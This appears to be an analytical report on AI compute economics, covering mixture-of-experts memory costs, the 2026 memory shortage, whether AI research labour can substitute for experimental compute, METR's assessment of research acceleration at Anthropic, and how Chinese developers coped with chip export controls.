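The table shows calculations for Tian and colleagues' two models, assuming B200 chips that draw one kilowatt each and do all arithmetic in BF16. Training needs at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight, its gradient and two running averages at 32 bits each.

| | Dense | Mixture-of-experts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6.1 billion | 17.5 billion | 2.9 times as many |
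| Active parameters | 6.1 billion | 0.85 billion | 7.2 times fewer |
| Training operations | 3.7 × 10^22 | 5.1 × 10^21 | 7.2 times fewer |
| Memory in training | 98 GB | 280 GB | 2.9 times as much |
| Training energy, both at 40% of peak speed | 11.3 MWh | 1.6 MWh | 7.2 times less |
| Training energy, sparse model at 12.4% | 11.3 MWh | 5.1 MWh | 2.2 times less |
| Operations per token in use | 12.2 billion | 1.7 billion | 7.2 times fewer |
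| Memory for weights in use | 12.2 GB | 35 GB | 2.9 times as much |

Sarkar and colleagues predict the 12.4 percent speed for the best design in their 256-chip example. That figure is probably too low for a model this small, which needs fewer chips and less communication. Chips also draw less than full power while waiting. The true energy saving is therefore likely between 2.2 and 7.2.

At equal speed, training the sparse model takes 2.9 times the memory for a seventh as long, so it uses less memory when multiplied by time. At 12.4 percent, it uses about 1.3 times as much by that measure.

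A model has to stay in memory while it is in use. Suppose a service runs one copy of either the sparse or the dense model and pays only for arithmetic and for memory to hold the weights. The sparse model is cheaper as long as memory makes up less than about 31 percent of the dense model's costs. If memory starts at 10 percent of those costs, its price has to rise about fourfold relative to arithmetic before the dense model becomes cheaper.

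Low precision can offset the extra memory. In NVFP4, the sparse model's weights take up about 10 gigabytes, less than the dense model's 12.2 in BF16. Quantisation therefore becomes more valuable as models get sparser. Moonshot, for example, uses the later stages of K3's training to adapt it to 4-bit weights.

### The memory shortage of 2026

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of the world's advanced memory. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) reports that demand from AI developers has caused shortages in other industries too.

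In October 2026, SK Hynix warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company had long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production. A month later, *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that SK Hynix's high-bandwidth memory had sold out through 2029. AI data centres were expected to take more than 70 percent of the high-end memory made in 2026.

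SK Hynix's profits show how much buyers were willing to pay for memory. In the third quarter, it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of about 80 percent. If memory and processors are gross complements, spending on the scarce input should rise, but growing demand for AI could also have raised it. SK Hynix planned to increase its investment in capacity by at least a third in 2026, to 40 trillion won, but new factories take years to build.

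Mixture-of-experts models did not cause the shortage by themselves. Long texts and large numbers of users also take up memory, and the number of AI chips was growing quickly whatever models ran on them. But a developer who turns to sparse models because processors are scarce needs more memory per unit of arithmetic. In their survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that isolated improvements "often shift bottlenecks rather than resolve them."

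Developers can also make the opposite trade, using more arithmetic to save memory. One way is to pass each token through the same layers more than once. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) predicts the best design for different amounts of memory, given a fixed training budget. With 10 gigabytes for the weights, the best model has 1.6 billion active parameters, 16 experts and no repeated layers. With 3 gigabytes, it has 1.0 billion active parameters and 8 experts, and uses its layers twice.

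## Replacing experimental compute with research labour

Laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, which use far more compute than the final training run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 percent to experiments. Other researchers found similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 models. A laboratory with OpenAI's split that could learn as much from half the experimental compute could make its final training run 5.5 times as large.

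Researchers can save experimental compute by planning trials more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models, stopping failed runs early and writing faster code. All of this takes labour, which until recently meant hiring people. AI agents now do part of the work, and a laboratory can add agents much faster than it can add staff. If the stock of chips stays fixed, the extra labour's effect on the rate of algorithmic improvement depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and experimental compute.

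### The research production function

Whitfill and Wu model the rate at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and θ is a constant. F is a CES function that combines K and L into research effort. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

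Suppose an AI system can do everything a human researcher can. Labour is then

L = H + A·K_inf/c,

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute used to run the AI researchers, and c is the compute one of them needed at the start. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find better algorithms. This is the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion.

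When AI does nearly all the work, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 1 percent to labour. If experimental compute stays fixed, research effort rises by less than 1 percent, in proportion to labour's share of research costs. Progress therefore accelerates only if

r × labour's share > 1.

As before, r is the return to research, which equals λ/(1 − φ) when progress is steady. The usual condition, r > 1, is enough only if labour is the one input that matters.

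The table shows the r needed for acceleration as labour grows, with equal weights on labour and compute in the CES formula.

| σ | Starting labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 20 |
| 0.83 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.58 | 2 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Adding labour makes acceleration steadily harder if σ is below 1 and easier if σ is above 1. In the second case, an r slightly above 1 is eventually enough.

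Estimates of r are mostly close to 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts it at 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. The central estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but none significantly so. Stockfish has the best data, but Epoch AI measured input by the number of tests of proposed changes, so the estimate reflects returns to experiments as much as returns to labour. If r is close to 1, a software intelligence explosion with fixed experimental compute needs a σ above 1 and a very large increase in labour.

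This assumes that the scarce input is the number of operations. If better algorithms also let a laboratory run more useful experiments on the same chips, both inputs grow together, and an r above 1 is enough whatever the value of σ. If the only useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, better algorithms do not allow more of them, because the models that researchers need to test improve just as fast. The dispute is therefore about how large an experiment has to be as well as about σ.

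### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They regressed compute per employee on wages relative to the price of compute, which gives σ if companies minimise costs:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant,

where w is the average wage and p is the price of an operation. The data covered 27 firm-years, each being one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and compute per employee rose by proportionally more. The regression gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

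A second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of operations, dividing research compute by the compute used to train the company's models. The largest models grew faster than the price of an operation fell, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not easily use people instead. In this version σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

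Both results depend on a guess about experimental compute, for which there was almost no data. *The Information* had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu assumed that the same ratio held at all four companies in every year.

The level of this ratio does not affect σ, because a constant factor changes only the constant in the regression. You's estimate implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final runs, which is 27 times the assumed ratio, although the two sources probably define training differently. A constant ratio of nine would give the same σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong. For example, if experiments took a growing share of compute as labour became relatively more expensive, the σ in the first version should be above 2.58.

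The assumption is a bigger problem in the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, although the regression is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, since research compute is calculated from it, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is unimpressive. In effect, the regression relates headcount to prices and training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be "badly wrong."

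The higher estimate is fragile for other reasons. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the latter result as qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes, and it is not statistically distinguishable from 1. Using local wages to isolate changes in labour costs that the companies did not cause made little difference, giving 2.77 for operations and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments.

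The version based on operations has better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, which fell from 2.58 to about zero. The study is better evidence that the size of useful experiments matters than for any particular σ.

### Epoch AI and Davidson on the manufacturing estimate

In a post on AI research, Epoch AI cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. It knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it offered this figure only as an example. It argued that inputs this complementary would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson responds to the post in a 2025 note for Forethought.

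Davidson calculated that a σ of about 0.7 would limit AI software progress to roughly six times its current speed, even with unlimited labour. This limit applies to speed rather than total improvement, and Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI had arrived at less than tenfold.

If manufacturing is a good guide, a σ of 0.7 may even be too high. A single laboratory looks more like one factory than a whole sector, and Oberfield and Raval estimated σ for individual factories at about 0.5 at most. At that value, unlimited labour would only double the laboratory's speed.

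Davidson considers a limit below ten times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times fairly implausible. With abundant labour, a laboratory could optimise every part of its software, come up with better ideas and run much smaller experiments. A washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent to these options. Davidson therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This estimate rests on judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the limit is low.

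Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times faster. That is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.7, because better human researchers alone would then produce all the speed-up that unlimited labour could. However, eight guesses are weak evidence against either number.

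Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because producers find new methods suited to the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days. But they would still have to find out which new methods work, and thinking faster does not speed up trial runs. Some long-run estimates are also still below 1. For energy, the average long-run price elasticity implies a σ of about 0.68.

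Davidson's objection to extrapolation is stronger. Most studies cover periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. This is as good a reason to distrust an elasticity near 1 as it is to distrust 0.7, since substitution could become much harder once a laboratory has made its experiments as small and efficient as possible.

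The two sides also disagree about whether near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Davidson argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were a bottleneck, and that it did not slow. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero, because more researchers could not then have made up for fewer experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly and partial substitution would have been enough to sustain progress. Some scale-dependent innovations may also go unnoticed without large runs.

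Finally, Davidson points out that laboratories can choose among several routes to better AI and will favour whichever needs the least compute. This resembles the switching between products that raises σ for manufacturing as a whole. The bottleneck Epoch AI describes would stop progress only if it affected every promising route.

Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. Davidson also concluded that compute would be unlikely to matter much in the early stages. The latter may be too optimistic even on Davidson's own figures, because with 1,000 times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83.

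Some later forecasts leave out the need for experimental compute. In Tadepalli's simulations of a software intelligence explosion, progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of cases. But the model includes compute only for running AI researchers, not for the experiments they need. A shortage of experimental compute could therefore make the true probability lower.

### The threshold for self-sustaining progress

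Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to estimate σ by asking how much better AI models raise research productivity overall. Progress sustains itself without any growth in compute or staff if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

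They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

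Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in a broader survey reported a gain of only 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. Faster engineers also do not speed up research in proportion if experiments need as much compute as before. But the latest models could have a larger effect per point than the average over all 16.

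The threshold is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so an estimate of 9 percent would exceed it. But research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation makes it doubtful that AI progress was self-sustaining by mid-2026 but does not rule it out.

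Adding automated labour also has diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each further 1 percent of speed. The agents' budget covered both their running costs and their experiments, so a shortage of experimental compute does not explain why their progress stalled. They seem to have run out of ideas they could find.

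### Better judgement in place of experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how much experimental compute a researcher can save by choosing better experiments. They created eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them unpublished so that no model could have seen them in training. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried out the experiments on a single H100 chip. The coding agent was the same in every run, and each run could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

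For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limits, but without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt. They then divided the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score by the chip time the model needed.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match the best experts with about 43 percent of their chip time. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a ratio of 0.03. Among the leading models, the ratio doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

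Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the scores after the full 40 hours. By that measure, the models' advantage over a simple baseline doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models are getting much faster at reaching a good result, but the best result they can reach is still improving at the same rate. That best result may matter more to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

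The ratio also does not measure σ. It rises because each new model is a better researcher, which is closer to input-saving progress than to using more researchers with less compute. The experiments ran one at a time, each on one chip, so a ratio of 2 means half the time on the same hardware, not the same time on half the hardware.

One part of the study comes closer to measuring substitution. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, instead of waiting. The model became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, while total cost rose 53 percent. The interval for the efficiency gain is 0.86 to 2.18, which is consistent with no improvement. In transcripts, the model more often predicted results and wrote down conditions for stopping an experiment early.

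Extra reasoning should be more cost-effective when the experiments are larger. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 was for the chip, so the AI labour cost nearly twice as much as the experiments. If each experiment needed a thousand chips, the same amount of reasoning would be a negligible part of the cost. The human attempts cost an average of $9,123, mostly in salaries.

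Larger experiments may also be harder to choose well. The tasks had quick, reliable scoring, which leading laboratories often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the ratio for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The human baseline had the scoring method, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who also lacked it.

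Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. Most of the better ones combined existing methods, so the efficiency gains may not carry over to research that depends on new ideas.

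Accurately predicting an experiment's result would save all the compute needed to run it. In a separate test on 1,173 past experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error possible given random variation. At the current rate, models would close 90 percent of that gap around October 2030.

### Anthropic's research pace

The best evidence from inside a leading laboratory comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, compute and staffing. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

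METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

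*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and sees no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it from continuing to accelerate over the next year.

But training compute is not the same as experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

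labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

If AI makes research labour twice as productive and the company also doubles experimental compute, the speed of progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55 percent of METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own contribution is below half. With experimental compute fixed, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of progress.

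Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this formula. The conclusion still depends on how much Anthropic increased its experimental compute, and the argument from incentives is not a measurement of that increase. The formula is also Cobb-Douglas, so it assumes that σ is 1 and cannot be used as evidence for that value.

The difference matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on METR's assessment, reads its findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If Tadepalli is right, progress may be fast enough,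 but it is doubtful that the increase can be attributed to AI.

METR's finding is therefore good evidence that AI labour speeds up research when compute is also growing, but weak evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's compute has not stopped growing.

### A decisive experiment

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Random assignment would solve the main problem with company data, which is that wages, chip prices, model sizes and research methods all changed together.

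The amounts would have to differ greatly. The table shows research speed as a multiple of its starting speed, assuming equal weights on labour and compute and no loss from duplicated work.

| σ | Twice the labour, same compute | Ten times the labour, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 3.0 |

Doubling the labour would hardly show whether σ is 0.5 or 2, because differences in luck and skill between teams would easily exceed the difference in speed between the two cases. With ten times the labour and a tenth of the compute, the two values give results that differ by a factor of 15.

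The same problem affects the cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Their answers could show how much each input matters now, but not how well one would replace the other in a severe shortage. Asking about a tenfold change would be more useful.

AI agents make the full experiment much cheaper, since a laboratory can vary their number and reasoning time without hiring anyone. The laboratory could give agents different budgets for reasoning and for chip time, each spanning several orders of magnitude, and record which combinations produce equally good algorithms. Those combinations would trace an isoquant, and its shape would give σ without any assumption about prices.

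The experiment should measure the compute-equivalent gain at a fixed training-run size, so that growth in training compute does not count as research progress. The teams would also need enough time to reorganise around their new mix of inputs, or the result would understate long-run substitution. The laboratory would then have to test the best methods in a large training run. If methods that agents developed with a tenth of the compute worked as well there as those from teams with more compute, that would be strong evidence against the view that research needs near-frontier experiments.

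## Chinese developers under chip export controls

American export controls are the closest thing to a deliberate experiment on whether AI developers can make up for scarce chips with other inputs. Since October 2022, the controls have kept Chinese developers from legally buying Nvidia's best AI chips, while American developers bought as many as they could get. In December 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American models. Chinese developers found ways to manage with less compute. But they also obtained many restricted chips and learned from research that American companies had funded, so the short lag is weaker evidence of substitution than it first appears.

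### The rules

The first controls stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with the H100's arithmetic speed but less than half the bandwidth between chips. The US Commerce Department banned the H800 a year later. The next chip for China, the H20, had plenty of fast memory but only about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. The department blocked its sale to China for a few months in 2025. China also restricts imports of Nvidia chips, as Ferreira (2026) notes in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, so American rules are only one cause of the shortage.

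Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency began mapping these rentals after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is around 330 B200s. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.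 It is too new to have affected any of the models discussed here.

### The compute gap

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares them with OpenAI. The dollar figures in the last two columns follow from the paper's percentages.

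| Company and period | Research and development compute | Final training runs | Experiments and other research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as either company on final training runs, and 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. The gap remained large in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two companies combined, according to Epoch AI.

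Export controls did not cause all of this difference, because MiniMax and Z.ai also had much less money. Z.ai's figure leaves out the hardware the company owns. Neither company made the leading Chinese models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot may have had more compute.

DeepSeek has published enough to calculate the size of its training runs. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, or about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's largest run grew roughly twofold a year, while AI training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on as much text as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the run took about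 2 × 10^25 operations.

### Doing more with the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this cost $5.6 million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. However, DeepSeek's figure covers only the final run, not earlier research and trial runs.

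Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 11 or 12 times as many as V3. Sparsity could account for most of the difference. Llama 3.1 is a dense model, while V3 uses 8 of its 256 routed experts for each token, or 3.1 percent. By Tian and colleagues' formula, this reduces the compute needed about sevenfold even in much smaller runs. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, which made each operation faster.

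Sparse models send a lot of data between chips, which was the H800's weakest point. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, giving up about 15 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity to make full use of the slow links. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Both measures are substitution in the ordinary sense, since DeepSeek accepted less arithmetic and a narrower choice of experts so that it needed less bandwidth.

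V4 no longer has the four-server limit. Its software divides the experts into waves. While the chips work on one wave, the links carry the tokens for the next wave and the results of the previous one. In tests of running models, this was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without the overlap. Communication adds no time as long as a chip has at least one gigabyte a second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second therefore needs about 163 gigabytes a second, and more bandwidth would not make it faster.

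The two inputs must still be used in fixed proportions, as when σ = 0, but new software has reduced the bandwidth needed. This is input-saving progress rather than substitution. It also created a new bottleneck, because the chips reach their power limits when arithmetic, memory and links are all busy at once.

With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory to keep track of earlier tokens.

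### Kernels and Chinese chips

Chinese developers have also put a lot of labour into writing faster kernels. DeepSeek replaced most of V4's hundreds of small standard operations with custom kernels that combine several steps. Moonshot wrote a kernel for K3's attention layers that processes a user's text 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast on the H20, according to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026).

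Some of this labour is now automated. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. In a 24-hour test, K3 cut the running time of two attention kernels by 55 and 74 percent. This matters because Moonshot has only roughly 300 employees, according to The Decoder. But the AI also runs on chips, so it saves compute only if the faster kernels save more than the AI uses to write them.

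Evidence that Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's is weaker. DeepSeek tested V4's overlapping software on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and Moonshot tested K3's kernel writing on chips from another, unnamed vendor. These tests show that software can move between suppliers' chips, but not that either company trained its best model on Chinese ones.

### Measured lags

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days each open-weight model trails the first public closed model to reach the same score on a general capabilities index. At release, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December 2026 because a month had passed since its release.

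Other measures give longer lags. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on its own cybersecurity tests. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
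| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, average of open models | 4 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Reasoning, DeepSeek's own estimate | 3–6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

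The longer lag on private tests suggests that public scores overstate how capable open models are. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, finds closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with the same scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. These comparisons also leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

Chinese developers' lag is shorter than the compute gap would suggest. Suppose a company has all of the leaders' methods but a twentieth of their training compute. If the leaders' algorithms improve tenfold a year and their training runs grow 4.5-fold, their effective compute grows 45-fold a year, and the company should be about nine months behind. If the leaders' training runs have stopped growing, it should be almost 16 months behind. On the same assumptions, a three-month lag corresponds to only 1.8 to 2.6 times less compute, so a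 factor of about 8 to 11 of the twentyfold gap remains unexplained.

Better engineering could explain part of it. Or Moonshot may never have had twenty times less compute in the first place.

### Chips the rules did not stop

DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and Chinese companies could buy H800s legally until late 2023. Since then, many restricted chips have reached China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about 750,000 chips.

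Part of the evidence is public. By value, China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, whereas China records where the goods were made, so servers that pass through Malaysia appear only in China's figures. Many of these are ordinary servers that are legal to sell to China. But shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for ordinary servers.

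Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, probably to train its models (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026).

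A single training run does not need many chips. If K3 took 2 × 10^25 operations, about 3,000 B200s at 40 percent of peak speed could have trained it in three months. That is nine times the number the new rule lets a data centre offer Chinese customers without a licence, but only 0.4 percent of the chips that Nanos and colleagues think reached China. Controls can therefore leave a country very short of compute without preventing one company from training a large model. The shortage is more likely to affect experiments and the number of users a company can serve.

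### Learning from the leaders

A company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by reading published papers and hearing which ideas worked or failed elsewhere. The $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on experiments and other research in 2024 therefore also helped its competitors.

If this is important, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent 22.6 percent and OpenAI 9.6 percent, which is consistent with that prediction. But Z.ai spent only 12.3 percent, and MiniMax's share would fall to around 12 percent without its video models. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

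Followers can also distil the leaders' models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges between MiniMax and Claude, more than for DeepSeek or Moonshot. At 5,000 tokens each, these exchanges would total 65 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the amount DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. They would cost $1.3 million at $20 per million tokens, the current price of Claude Opus 5.5. Distillation on this scale is valuable in post-training, though it can't replace pre-training. A small number of good answers can teach a model how to reason and use tools, and producing those answers independently could take a lot of reinforcement learning.

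Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out about five weeks before K3, so its answers could have influenced only the last stages of training. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks distillation clearly contributed but is nowhere near the whole explanation, and that K3 performs about as well as one would expect from a model of its size.

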